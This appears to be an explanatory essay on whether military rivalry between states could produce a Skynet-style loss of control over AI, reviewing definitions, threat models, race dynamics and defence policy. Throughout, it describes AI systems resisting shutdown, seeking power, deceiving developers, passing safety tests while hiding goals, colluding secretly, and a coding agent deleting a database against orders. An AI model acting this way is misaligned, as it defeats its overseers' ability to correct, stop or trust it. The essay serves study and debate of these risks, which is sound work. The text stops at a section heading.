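# Could military competition between states lead to a Skynet-style loss of control over AI?

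## What a Skynet-style loss of control would be

Skynet is the fictional military computer system in the *Terminator* films, a series that James Cameron began in 1984. In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), the name stands for the fear that a state will put a machine in charge of its weapons and that the machine will then turn on people, including its makers. Competition between states could lead to this because a government that expects a rival to automate its forces may conclude that it has to automate first, even if it doubts the technology. AI researchers and newspaper columnists often mean different things by Skynet, and the evidence for some of those things is much better than for others.

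### The story and its parts

*Terminator 2* (1991) gives the fullest account of Skynet's origin. A company called Cyberdyne Systems becomes the largest supplier of computers to the US armed forces. It refits stealth bombers to fly without crews, the bombers perform perfectly, and Congress funds Skynet, which removes human decisions from strategic defence. Skynet goes online on 4 August 1997, learns rapidly and becomes self-aware on 29 August. Its operators panic and try to shut it down. Skynet responds with a nuclear attack on Russia, and Russia retaliates against the United States. Most of humanity dies, and the survivors fight Skynet's machines for decades.

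A Skynet-style loss of control combines four things that need not happen together: people give a machine command of weapons, the machine comes to pursue a goal that nobody intended, it resists shutdown, and the harm is irreversible.

In the film, the handover follows from the bombers' perfect record, but real arguments for handing control to AI rely more on speed. In the Scientific American opinion article *Has AI Already Brought Us the Terminator Future?*, Tamlyn Hunt of the University of California, Santa Barbara, cites a 2023 remark by Kathleen Hicks, then US deputy defense secretary, that AI "improves our decision advantage". Hunt worries that this reasoning applies to every kind of weapon, including nuclear ones, even though leaders in a nuclear crisis need more time, not less. His piece is advocacy, and he concedes that the experts he interviewed did not agree on exactly what the threat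 was.

A Skynet-style loss of control does not require self-awareness, although popular treatments rely on it. A 2026 column on the South African site Stuff, for example, imagines machines sentient enough to notice that human energy use threatens their own supply. But a machine can protect something without feeling anything, as a chess program does when it defends its king. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific review by an international group of researchers led by Yoshua Bengio, defines the relevant abilities, such as deception and evading oversight, purely by a system's outputs and their effects, without assuming consciousness.

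In the argument, misalignment takes the place of self-awareness. Misalignment is a gap between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or operators want. It can arise when developers train a system on an imperfect stand-in for their goal. In one experiment described in the same report, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, but no better at producing correct ones. A system may also learn the wrong general rule from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place.

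Power-seeking can explain why an AI system would resist shutdown. It means pursuing resources, access or survival because these help the system reach its other goals. A system assigned to intercept missiles cannot do so while it is off. If training has made it good at finding and removing obstacles, it can treat an operator with an off switch as another obstacle, even without any hatred of humanity.

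The Skynet of the films is also a superintelligence, the term researchers use for AI that far exceeds capable humans at most cognitive tasks. They use artificial general intelligence (AGI) for AI that matches capable humans at those tasks. A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. Whether a loss of control requires superintelligence depends a good deal on how loss of control is defined.

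### How bad, and for how long

Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system whose actions matter to them. Published definitions differ mainly in how severe and lasting the loss must be.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) reserved the term "loss of control" for AI systems that operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". The 2026 edition instead requires that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible", as quoted in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026). The change matters for military cases because the newer definition would still cover a state that had a path to regaining control of a rogue weapons network but lost a city in the process. The definition in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is much broader. It covers any risk from people losing the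 ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", and lists power-seeking among the possible sources (quoted in full in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, 2025).

An example from *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) shows how far apart these definitions are. A coding system wiped a company's production database after its user had explicitly told it to change nothing. This is arguably a loss of control under the European definition, but not under the Bengio group's, because the user could easily take charge again.

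Stix and colleagues, who work at the safety organisation Apollo Research, propose to treat loss of control as a matter of degree along two axes. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm. They divide the resulting space into three regions:

- Deviation covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience and that people can contain fairly easily. Its upper limit is about $1.4 billion of economic damage, a threshold that the researchers took from a US government risk assessment and adjusted for inflation.
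- Bounded loss of control covers great damage that people can contain only with difficulty, possibly at great cost.
- Strict loss of control covers events of maximal severity and permanence, such as human extinction.

A review of 130 works found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four official definitions of loss of control. Only 12 were detailed enough to estimate the damage. Four of those ended in extinction and one in a large-scale war.

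The weak point of this scheme is its measurement. The researchers used economic damage for both axes, so their graph cannot show an event that is catastrophic but brief, or permanent but mild. Both are possible where weapons are involved. An automated system could start a nuclear exchange that people halt within the hour, and *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* notes that even an irrecoverable loss of control need not end in catastrophe.

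Definitions also differ on whether the AI must actively cause the loss. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes both people passively ceding control and AI systems actively undermining it. The loss-of-control chapter of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* covers only the active kind and leaves over-reliance on machines mostly to a chapter on human autonomy. Military readers may understand the term differently. Stix and colleagues found US defence documents that use "loss of control" for an enemy's seizure of a nuclear or autonomous weapon, for stolen information, and for near-accidents in air combat.

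### Control as setting and reaching goals

In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) object that this literature describes loss of control without first defining control. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. This definition focuses on people's aims and only secondarily on the machine. By this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, because it happens anyway, and someone who plans to win the lottery honestly is not in control either, because winning depends on luck.

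A person, an army or a state has to meet four requirements to be in control in this sense. It must be able to set goals and replace them when they fail. It must have a working control loop, a repeating cycle of sensing its situation, deciding what to do and intervening. It must have what the cyberneticist Ross Ashby called requisite variety, which means enough capacity to respond to whatever happens around it. A missile defence that can shoot down any one missile but not a thousand at once lacks requisite variety. Finally, the goals of its parts must be aligned closely enough with the goals of the whole. If a delivery driver steals the parcels, the company has lost control of its deliveries even though the driver is in full control of the truck.

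On this account, people can lose control because of AI without the AI gaining any. In war, for example, an autonomous weapon that kills someone ends that person's ability to set goals at all. An AI system that advises a government on whether to go to war can shape a strategic goal, which then determines many smaller ones. The most instructive case that Chin and colleagues construct involves no AI-controlled weapon. An AI surveillance system on a tense border proves too error-prone to trust. The government feels exposed and sends troops to cover the gap, the neighbouring state mistakes this for preparation to attack, and a small, repairable fault leads to armed conflict. Political scientists call the mechanism behind this escalation a security dilemma, in which one state's steps to protect itself make others feel less safe, so they respond in kind.

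Chin and colleagues mention Skynet once, in a passage on humanity as a whole. They argue that earlier weapons changed what armies could do, while AI also plays a part in deciding what to do, and that states give it this role because the other side might be doing the same. They fear that this response could be worse than the threat it is meant to counter, with the "Skynet" scenario as the extreme case. They acknowledge that there is no evidence yet of AI driving humanity towards conflict.

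They claim that people can lose control to AI far below the level of superintelligence, and that the potential for this has existed for a long time. This is true under their definition, which is broad enough to count missed trains and lost elections as losses of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term for a system beyond anyone's reach, and a faulty border camera does not show that such a system is near. The four requirements still apply under this narrower definition. An army can fail to meet any of them while all its machines are still quite limited, and the failure may leave it less able to notice or stop something worse.

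### Misuse, malfunction and chosen war

A Skynet-style loss of control is the extreme case in which an AI with access to military force acts against its operators and resists their attempts to stop it, and people cannot regain control. Other dangers of military AI could kill as many people, but they can be distinguished by whether anyone wanted the harm and by what happens when the responsible people try to stop the system.

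In deliberate misuse, someone wants the harm and the system obeys. A dictator who orders drones to fire on a crowd still controls them. In a weapon malfunction, nobody wants the harm, but the weapon does not resist its operators' control. A missile with a faulty guidance chip, for example, does not hide the fault. In a war that people choose, leaders want the fighting, and AI may make the war faster or bloodier while doing exactly what they ask.

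These categories overlap, though. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that someone might design or instruct an AI system to undermine human control, and the Singapore document adds that people might deliberately release a highly autonomous one. In such cases, misuse causes the loss of control. Stix and colleagues distinguish misalignment from "pure malfunctions" and hold that either could cause a loss of control, so completely solving the alignment problem would still leave some of the danger.

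A flash war is harder to classify. The term means fighting that starts or escalates through the interaction of automated systems faster than people can intervene. It is modelled on the stock market's Flash Crash of 2010. According to Chin and colleagues, ordinary algorithms fell into a rapid feedback loop and briefly crashed prices, though none of them disobeyed its owner. In a flash war, too, each side's systems might follow their instructions exactly, and each side might still have a working off switch but no time to use it. That would be a grave loss of control as Chin and colleagues define it, but not a Skynet-style one.

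### Five steps and four cases

The claim that military competition could lead to a Skynet-style outcome breaks down into five premises:

1. Rivalry: states compete for military advantage through AI, and each sees a rival's lead as a danger to itself.
2. Haste: this competition pushes them, or the companies that supply them, to build and field systems before they know how to keep those systems under control.
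3. Delegation: armed forces give such systems authority to decide or act where a person did so before, including over the use of force.
4. Defiance: a system with that authority acts against its operators' intentions and works against their attempts to correct or stop it.
5. Permanence: people fail to regain control, or regain it only at ruinous cost.

The security dilemma is one source of rivalry. Haste can take the form of a race to the bottom, in which each party lowers its safety standards because it expects the others to do so. The formal model of such a race uses the term enmity for how bad a rival's success is for a team, from 0 (indifferent) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). Delegation comes in degrees. At the cautious end, a human in the loop must approve an action before the system carries it out. At the other end is the automation of nuclear command and control, the people, procedures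 and machines that warn of attack and pass on orders to use nuclear weapons. The usual historical example of such automation is the Soviet Perimeter system.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a shorter list of conditions: sufficient capabilities, a harmful propensity, and a deployment environment that allows the system to do harm. Capabilities and propensity together amount to defiance, and the deployment environment corresponds to delegation. On this view, rivalry and haste are not strictly necessary, since a state without enemies could in principle build a system like Skynet through carelessness, but they explain why anyone would take the risk. The report adds that strategic pressure, and the belief that early adopters gain a lasting advantage, already shape decisions about where to deploy AI.

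Four cases show that some of the premises can be true while others are false. In these cases, the drone swarm and the planning system belong to a state with a serious military rival.

| Case | Rivalry | Haste | Delegation | Defiance | Permanence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A drone swarm ignores its recall order | Yes | Possibly | Yes | Depends on the cause | No |
| Officers always accept a planning system's advice | Yes | Possibly | In practice, though not on paper | No | Possibly |
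| A laboratory model breaks into outside computers | Mostly commercial | Possibly | Not over force | In part | No |
| Skynet | Yes | Implied | Yes | Yes | At ruinous cost |

Whether the swarm meets the condition of defiance depends on why the recall failed. If an enemy jammed the radio link, the swarm malfunctioned because its designers failed to plan for jamming. If the drones received the order but carried on because training had rewarded them for destroying targets and a recall meant destroying fewer, that is defiance, and it requires neither sentience nor great intelligence. An observer on the ground might not be able to tell which had happened. In either case, the swarm can kill many people before its batteries run down, but it cannot replace itself or hold out against its owners for long.

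The planning system is almost the reverse, because it never disobeys. A human signs every order but gradually stops exercising any real judgement over them. Psychologists call the tendency to over-rely on automated output automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when the correction took extra effort. Headquarters staff under fire would presumably do no better, although an annotation task is weak evidence about how generals behave. Chin and colleagues mention a US major general, William Taylor, whose use of ChatGPT for leadership decisions came to light in 2025, but consulting a chatbot is a long way from deferring to it. The loss of control would become permanent through loss of skill. In a clinical study that the same safety report cites, doctors' ability to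 detect tumours unaided was about 6% lower after several months of work with AI assistance. A staff that had forgotten how to plan could not easily take back control, even though it could still switch the system off.

A laboratory model that breaks into outside computers, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026 when they attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, behaves the most like Skynet, but its circumstances are the least similar because nobody has given it weapons. Such a model crosses limits that its operators meant it to respect, which is one part of defiance. The other part, working against attempts to stop it, needs separate evidence in each case. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three features of a deployment that affect the danger: how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI has access to, and what it has permission to do. A break-in widens access without anyone's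 permission, so an AI system may be able to reach something important even if its owner never put it in charge of it.

Skynet satisfies all five premises, two of them with qualifications. The films only imply haste, through the 25 days between Skynet's activation and its attack. The loss of control is also less permanent than people tend to remember, because the human resistance destroys Skynet's defence grid in 2029, thirty-two years after the bombs fall. It would therefore count as Bounded rather than Strict on the scale of Stix and colleagues. It still meets the fifth premise, which requires only that nobody can regain control without unbearable losses.

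## How writers on catastrophic risk treat military AI

Writers on catastrophic AI risk largely agree that rivalry between states makes a loss of control more likely, but they disagree about where the dangerous system would come from. In one account, companies and governments racing to build AGI leave too little time for safety work, and a general-purpose system escapes its developers' control, whether or not anyone has armed it. In the other, armed forces give AI weapons and authority because their rivals might do so, and even an ordinary failure can then kill millions.

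If the laboratory account is right, the first system to escape will be one of the most capable models of its time, the early signs will appear in developers' tests, and a worldwide ban on autonomous weapons would barely reduce the danger. If the military account is right, the danger grows with the authority that armed forces hand over to AI and depends much less on how capable it is. The early signs would be shorter decision times, automatic retaliation and false alarms, and a pause in AGI development would leave most of the risk in place.

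Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) and the scenario *AI 2027* (2025) clearly give the laboratory account. Kevin Warwick's *March of the Machines* (1997) is closer to the military account. Several other works include both, often in separate chapters.

### From robot armies to superintelligence

Warwick, a British professor of cybernetics, argued that machines would become more intelligent than people and that a machine takeover was therefore almost inevitable. He wrote that economic incentives drive automation in general and that arms races push robotic weapons towards greater autonomy, a pressure that would be hard to curb. Machines could take over without starting out with any intention of doing so, because among machines that modify themselves, those that drift towards a "will to survive" are more likely to resist a shutdown.

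Warwick's book contains little technical detail, and reviewers found it easy to attack. His publisher also hurt his credibility by promising robots with the brain power of cats within five years. John Durant objected in the New Statesman to a passage in which the chess computer Deep Blue deliberately lets Garry Kasparov win their 1996 match. V. I. Medvedev and A. A. Aldasheva replied in the journal Human Physiology that people could use other machines to fight any that rebelled. That would work less well if an army's machines all ran the same software, since they would probably share the same faults.

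Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, was concerned more with general intelligence than with robots. He argued that almost any final goal would give an AI system reasons to seek power, protect its goals from change, and improve its own abilities and technology. A system that improves itself might give itself, or whoever controls it, a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a large enough lead to dominate the world. It might also cooperate while weak and turn on its makers once strong, which Bostrom called a treacherous turn. Rivalry matters in this account because the winner would gain so much, and Bostrom helped write the formal model of a race in which teams skimp on safety. But the system could take over without being put in charge of an army, because a superintelligence could make or seize whatever weapons it needed.

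### An AI that arms itself

*Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI*, a chapter by Turchin and Denkenberger in a 2019 collection, argues that any AI system whose goals cover the whole surface of the Earth will acquire the means to defeat or deter its potential enemies. These include owners who might switch it off, states, and rival AI projects, and the system cannot be sure of reaching its goals while they can stop it. Turchin and Denkenberger call this a militarisation drive and hold that it applies even to an AI system that wants the best for humanity. They also think that rival projects may stay close enough to fight, whereas Bostrom expected the leading project's advantage to grow. They estimate that if a thousand teams succeeded at random times over a single year, the first two would be about eight hours apart, but they concede that most existing teams work on narrow AI,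 meaning systems confined to specific tasks.

The chapter also combines the two accounts. In Bostrom's version the AI revolts against its makers, but Turchin and Denkenberger think an early revolt is the harder path to power, because the system would have to escape and improve itself at the same time, with its owners among its enemies. A system would advance faster with its owners' help, and militaries are the owners most likely to help it dominate the outside world. A military project in which people and AI cooperate would therefore tend to win, and the AI could still turn on its makers afterwards. The plot of *Terminator 2* is similar, except that Skynet turns on its makers before they have won anything.

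Turchin and Denkenberger found an early version of this idea in Stanisław Lem's 1959 novel *The Investigation*, in which a character predicts that the United States and the Soviet Union will perfect their bombs and then automate their military headquarters. Each side would have to keep expanding its strategic computer, because the side whose computer could predict further ahead would win. Parliaments would lose their say over the funding, since a single debate could let the enemy take the lead.

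A shorter part of the chapter describes dangers that don't depend on AI improving itself. It lists five functions of an advanced military AI: strategic planning, control of forces, nuclear warning and retaliation, weapons development, and cyberattack. A failure in any one could be catastrophic. For example, a planning system might advise its government to strike now or lose forever, or a control system might send a wrong command to every unit. This list is hard to reconcile with the chapter's earlier claim that an AI without the subgoal of world domination would probably have a negligible effect. The five failures are the stronger part of the argument because they assume much less about future AI.

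The other half depends on AI systems that improve themselves. Salib (2026) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that such self-improvement is less likely than most people assume, because a system able to build a more capable successor would have much the same reasons to fear that successor as people have to fear the system. Turchin and Denkenberger also describe a "parent" AI that cannot be sure of switching off a cleverer "child", but they expect the parent to look for a technical solution, whereas Salib expects restraint. An arms race would make that restraint harder to maintain. Turchin and Denkenberger warn that a team that learns a rival's AI has begun to improve itself may start its own AI's self-improvement before it is ready.

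### One overview, two stories

In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside of the Center for AI Safety sort the dangers into malicious use, an AI race, organisational risks and rogue AIs. They put military rivalry under the AI race, which they call a structural risk because competition pushes everyone towards results that nobody wants. Power-seeking and deception come under rogue AIs, which they call an internal risk because the danger lies in the technology itself.

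They illustrate these categories with invented stories. In "Automated Warfare", military officials find that AI systems reliably make better decisions than people. A new weapon then shortens the warning time before an attack, and the officials reluctantly give the systems power to retaliate. They would prefer a world in which every country automated less, but they do not trust their adversaries to hold back. One day a system detects an attack that is not happening and, without disobeying any order, retaliates and sets off a flash war.

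"Treacherous Turn" describes a scenario with no military involvement, in which a company trains a system that learns to pass every safety test while keeping a goal of self-preservation. Once people depend on the system so heavily that switching it off would be extremely disruptive, it secures some of its hardware against a shutdown.

Skynet combines the authority of the military systems with the defiance of the company's system. Hendrycks and colleagues mention ways the two could occur together. A rogue AI might offer advanced weapons to a country that lags behind in return for protection, and competitive pressure might lead people to deploy systems they control only imperfectly.

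They also explain why leaders who understand the danger might accept it anyway. Suppose that making weapons more autonomous brings a 10 per cent chance of losing control over superhuman AI, while refraining brings a 99 per cent chance of losing a war. Leaders who see the war as a struggle for survival may choose the weapons. These numbers are only illustrative, but the choice depends heavily on how bad leaders think defeat would be. If extinction counts as a loss of 1 and defeat as a loss of *L*, the weapons carry an expected loss of 0.10 and refraining carries one of 0.99 × *L*. The weapons have the lower expected loss whenever *L* is above roughly 0.1, which means that leaders consider defeat at least a tenth as bad as extinction. This calculation makes the weapons look better than they are, because it assumes that they remove the risk of defeat. If the enemy automates as well, that risk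 returns, and each side adds its own chance of losing control.

Textbooks also keep the two accounts apart. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) class autonomous weapons as misuse and treacherous turns as misalignment, and treat race dynamics as a "risk amplifier" that makes every other risk more likely and more severe. They stress that most real cases will combine several causes. But they still group autonomous weapons with bioweapons and hacking, as tools that do what somebody wants, which leaves no obvious place in their classification for a weapon that turns on its owner.

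In one version of the military account, the weapon is itself software. MINT Lab's *AI in War and by the Military*, an overview of the research, describes an argument by Dubber and Lazar (2025) that the most urgent military threat comes from autonomous agents that plan and carry out cyberattacks from start to finish. These agents would not need to be superintelligent. Unlike a tank, software can copy itself, spread its computing across many machines and keep its data in several places at once. Such an agent would presumably be hard to recall once something had gone wrong, so it comes closer to Skynet than a drone that stops when its battery runs out.

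### The race as a scenario

*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three colleagues published in April 2025, turns the laboratory account into a detailed story. A fictional American company called OpenBrain uses AI agents to speed up its own research. China steals one of its models and stays only months behind. OpenBrain's researchers then find signs that their newest system is deceiving them, and a committee of company and government officials has to decide whether to return to an older model or continue with the new one. In the "race" ending, the committee continues because it fears China. The next system wins the officials' trust, the two countries build up robot forces against each other, and their AI systems secretly make a deal. In 2030 the AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

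People lose control of the AI systems before governments build the robot forces those systems will run, so the committee makes the decisive mistake and the robot forces matter less to the plot than they seem to. In the alternative ending, the United States slows down and develops systems that people can oversee, but a small group of people ends up with enormous power. A scenario like this can show that a chain of events is coherent, but not that it is likely, because the writers choose how each decision turns out.

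The *International AI Safety Report 2026* leans towards the laboratory account simply because it covers only general-purpose AI. This leaves out most of the narrow systems that the military account relies on, such as software that recognises targets for a missile. The report does list the deployment environment among its conditions for a loss of control, and a weapons network could be that environment.

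### Three risks of a race

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, bring the laboratory account into the study of international relations. They complain that the field's research on AI and war has focused overwhelmingly on narrow AI, and they call any analysis that ignores the possibility of superintelligence escaping human control "drastically incomplete". *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from Marine Corps University Press, describes a similar attitude among military experts, who until recently could dismiss AI futurists with ridicule.

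Rendall and colleagues see three risks in a race between the United States and China. One is that the United States might lose, since at most one side can win. They say little more about this risk, although advocates of racing worry about it most.

Another is war, and here they draw on older ideas about arms races. Automation leaves less time for decisions in a crisis and might extend to nuclear launches. AI is harder to count than missiles or aircraft, and measurements of its capabilities are unreliable, so both sides might enter a war expecting to win. If one side seemed about to gain a decisive advantage, the other might attack to prevent it. Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that such an attack would happen. Policymakers tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, it is unclear whether sabotage would stop a rival's programme, and both countries have nuclear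 weapons. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence. But the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba in 1962, and Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, is already a possible cause of conflict.

Rendall and colleagues consider only the third risk, loss of control, to be new. A race would shorten the time available for alignment research and draw money and people away from it. It would also make cooperation on safety harder and encourage secrecy, so that fewer outsiders could question what developers were doing. It might tempt programmers to loosen restraints. The least cautious developer could decide the outcome for everyone, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. A 2020 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, and several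 of the people running them dismissed concerns about safety.

Some writers on catastrophic risk compare power-seeking in AI systems with the way states pursue power in realist theories of international relations. States will probably demand AI that serves their own interests and not humanity's, so the strongest systems may come from governments that want more influence abroad. People and an AI system could also face a security dilemma with each other. If people feared that the system was about to gain the upper hand, and the system predicted that they would shut it down, each would have a reason to strike first even if both would rather cooperate. This would explain both the shutdown attempt in *Terminator 2* and Skynet's response to it.

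Some writers treat the danger of misalignment as a reason to race. The investor and former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that a healthy American lead would let the United States slow down later and spend the extra time on safety. Rendall and colleagues answer that his plan requires China to accept the lead without going to war, and that a US government that won the race might not care enough about safety to slow down. An American monopoly on superintelligence could also help a dictator take power in the United States. These are good objections, and they show that the plan depends on politics, but a lead could still help a government that did care about safety.

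They say less about armed forces. They discuss automated weapons almost entirely as part of the risk of war, and the system that escapes human control comes from a race to superintelligence, so they too mostly keep the two risks separate. They also compare people who speculate about a superintelligence's military abilities to gorillas trying to work out how humans might defeat them. If that is right, it also limits confidence in forecasts of what such a system would do to its makers. Their argument about haste is stronger because it concerns the behaviour of companies and governments.

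### Critics of the framing

Some critics think the greater danger is AI that obeys the wrong people. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that if AGI gives its owner a decisive advantage, a person or group with full control of it could use it to dominate the world. Solving alignment would not remove this risk. Even if people prevented such misuse for a time, it could happen later, when the technology, the institutions or the people in charge had changed. Turchin and Denkenberger add that good methods of control could attract the worst owners, because they would remove a reason for even reckless people who want power to hold back from using AI.

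This is a serious objection to anyone who treats a rebellious machine as the whole problem, but most of the writers discussed here do not. Hendrycks and colleagues treat malicious use as a separate category, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue against racing on grounds of misuse as well as misalignment. Misuse and loss of control can still call for different remedies. Concentrating advanced AI in one well-guarded project might reduce the chance that a careless developer loses control, but it would also make that project a more attractive target for a would-be dictator.

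Another objection is that AI companies gain from warnings of catastrophe. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, argued in 2023 that some large technology companies were stoking fears of extinction to avoid competition from open-source AI. Such a motive would not make the warnings false. Firms can also profit from the opposing case against regulation, which its supporters bolster with warnings about China. Rendall and colleagues note that many of the leading experts who signed a 2023 statement on extinction risk are independent of industry.

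The Center for AI Safety issued that statement, which called for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, four AI researchers writing in the magazine Noema, responded that the Hollywood plot of a murderous superintelligence distracts regulators and researchers from more pressing harms, such as surveillance, disinformation and the military misuse of AI. They accept that AI could kill millions if states built it into autonomous nuclear strike systems. But they think a flawed and rather unintelligent system is more likely to cause such a disaster than a superintelligent one, and they point out that the doomsday machine in the film *Dr. Strangelove* ran on a very simple program. Their objection therefore weakens the laboratory account but, if anything, strengthens the military one.

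Richards and colleagues argue, against the laboratory account, that any path to extinction has checkpoints. AI systems depend on people for electricity, chips and repairs, and fully automating these industries would take a long time and be easy to notice. Autonomous control over weapons of mass destruction is another checkpoint, and they say people should do everything possible to stop a government that builds it. But military competition makes this checkpoint less reliable, because states keep such programmes secret and a government that learns of a rival's system may respond by building one too.

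Turchin and Denkenberger argue that AI safety researchers underestimated powerful AI in the hands of existing armed forces because the Skynet example had come to seem vulgar. If they are right, the film made this danger look absurd and drew too much attention to another, and both effects made ordinary military failures easier to overlook.

Hendrycks and colleagues reply to the charge that future risks distract from present ones by arguing that society can address both together, just as it researches many diseases at once. They add that early attention costs less, citing a report for the US Department of Defense according to which about 75 per cent of the decisions most critical to a system's safety occur early in its development. Richards and colleagues answer that money, legislation and attention are limited. For instance, societies spend little on defence against asteroids, although an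 impact could end civilisation, because other problems are more urgent.

Much of this dispute is about probability. Richards and colleagues call extinction through rogue AI extremely unlikely and compare the case for prioritising it to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite loss outweighs everything else however improbable it is. They do not estimate the probability numerically, although the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith has tried to. Even a 1 per cent chance of extinction would justify making it a priority without assuming an infinite loss. Expert opinion gives some reason not to treat the chance as negligible. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40 per cent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Power-seeking is far short of extinction, though, and the researchers were guessing about something that nobody has yet observed at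 that scale.

Some harms that were hypothetical when Richards and colleagues wrote have also since become real. Rendall and colleagues cite investigations of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face as evidence that AI systems already knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward. A regulator working to prevent such break-ins would be addressing a present harm that is also the kind of early sign the laboratory account predicts.

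On military AI, the two sides want some of the same things. Richards and colleagues expect general agreement that autonomous AI should stay out of the chain of command for nuclear weapons, which would help whether the system was highly intelligent or just faulty. They see a conflict over rules on the open release of AI models. Restrictions might make it harder for a dangerous system to spread, but they could also hinder efforts to make AI more transparent and to prevent monopolies.

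## Whether states are racing, and what talk of a race does

People who fear an AI race and people who want to win one both tend to assume that the United States and China are already in it, but "race" can mean at least three kinds of contest. In an arms race, two states build up their forces against each other unusually fast. In general technological competition, countries try to develop and adopt a useful technology before others, largely for economic reasons. In a race to superintelligence, each side tries to be first to build a system so capable that its owner could dominate everyone else.

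Evidence that states are competing in one of these contests is weak evidence that they are competing in the others. A government can subsidise factory robots without any interest in superintelligence, and an army can buy software that recognises tanks without raising its budget much. Rivalry, the first step towards a Skynet-style outcome, could exist even if no government were trying to build superintelligence.

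### Military AI and the definition of an arms race

Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, argued in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that military competition over AI did not qualify as an arms race. He used a definition from a 1979 article by Michael Wallace, which requires that the states have roughly comparable capabilities and that their foreign and defence policies depend heavily on each other. Their military spending must also grow abnormally fast at the same time, because of the rivalry and not domestic causes. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation. In an arms race it exceeds 10 per cent and can reach 20 or 25.

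The United States and China arguably met the conditions on capabilities and interdependence, but Scharre thought they clearly failed the one on spending. Bloomberg Government counted about $5 billion of AI-related research and development in the US defence budget for fiscal year 2020, roughly 0.7 per cent of a total above $700 billion. A budget of that size would grow by $28 billion to $35 billion in a year at the rate Wallace considered normal, so the Pentagon's spending on AI research and development was less than a fifth of one normal annual increase. Private companies spent far more on AI, but mostly not on weapons.

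The answer changes if AI spending is measured by itself. According to *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a 2026 article in the AI policy publication Transformer, the Pentagon's AI budget request rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. That is about 31 per cent a year before inflation, which would be an arms-race rate if Wallace's thresholds applied to a single technology. But AI spending started so low that the increase hardly affected the total military budget. The gap between $5 billion and $800 million also shows how little agreement there is about what counts as AI spending. Both figures cover only the United States, so they can't establish that two countries are racing. Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the AI company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States, but his company was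 seeking Pentagon contracts at the time.

Scharre preferred to call the situation a security dilemma, which can leave both sides worse off without any surge in spending. German interest in chemical weapons before the gas attacks of the First World War, for instance, came partly from fear of French work on poison gas. Both armies suffered more as a result, and neither gained a significant advantage. Scharre also allowed a looser sense of "arms race", borrowed from biology, in which predators and prey keep adapting to each other. Armed forces could do the same by automating more and more to keep up with the other side's speed.

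He mainly warned that states could harm themselves by believing in a race that did not exist. If commanders think a rival is about to field a new system, they may field their own before testing it properly. He gave the example of the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane. It crashed four times during development, killing 30 US service members. Government investigators found that schedule pressure had led the programme to run only 33 of 103 planned tests of an aerodynamic hazard called a vortex ring state. The same hazard caused a crash in April 2000 that killed 19 people.

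The programme's manager blamed a funding deadline, not a foreign rival, so the Osprey shows that armed forces skip tests under pressure, but not that races make them do it. Scharre infers that a perceived race would add to existing pressures. Programmes can rush ahead of testing even when procurement is slow. The F-35 fighter took 25 years from conception to its first operational deployment, yet it entered production before its first test flight.

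Scharre advised governments to invest in testing, tell rivals they were doing so, and stop talking about an "AI arms race". In May 2021 Kathleen Hicks, the deputy defense secretary, ordered a testing framework that included monitoring AI systems as they ran. The department has since changed direction. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. He wrote that military AI would be a race "for the foreseeable future", and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He listed testing and certification among the "blockers" to eliminate and created a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not in statute. He wanted the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of public release, and threatened the funding of military exercises that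 made no meaningful use of AI.

This is the attitude Scharre warned about, although an order to hurry does not prove that the department has fielded untested weapons. Hegseth does not define "alignment", so he may not have meant what AI researchers mean by it. He uses the phrase "AI arms race", but what he describes may not pass Wallace's test. He attributes the pace to innovation by American companies, which is a domestic cause, and the memorandum refers to "adversaries" without naming China. It also promises "substantial resources" for computing power without giving a total.

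### What the two governments want

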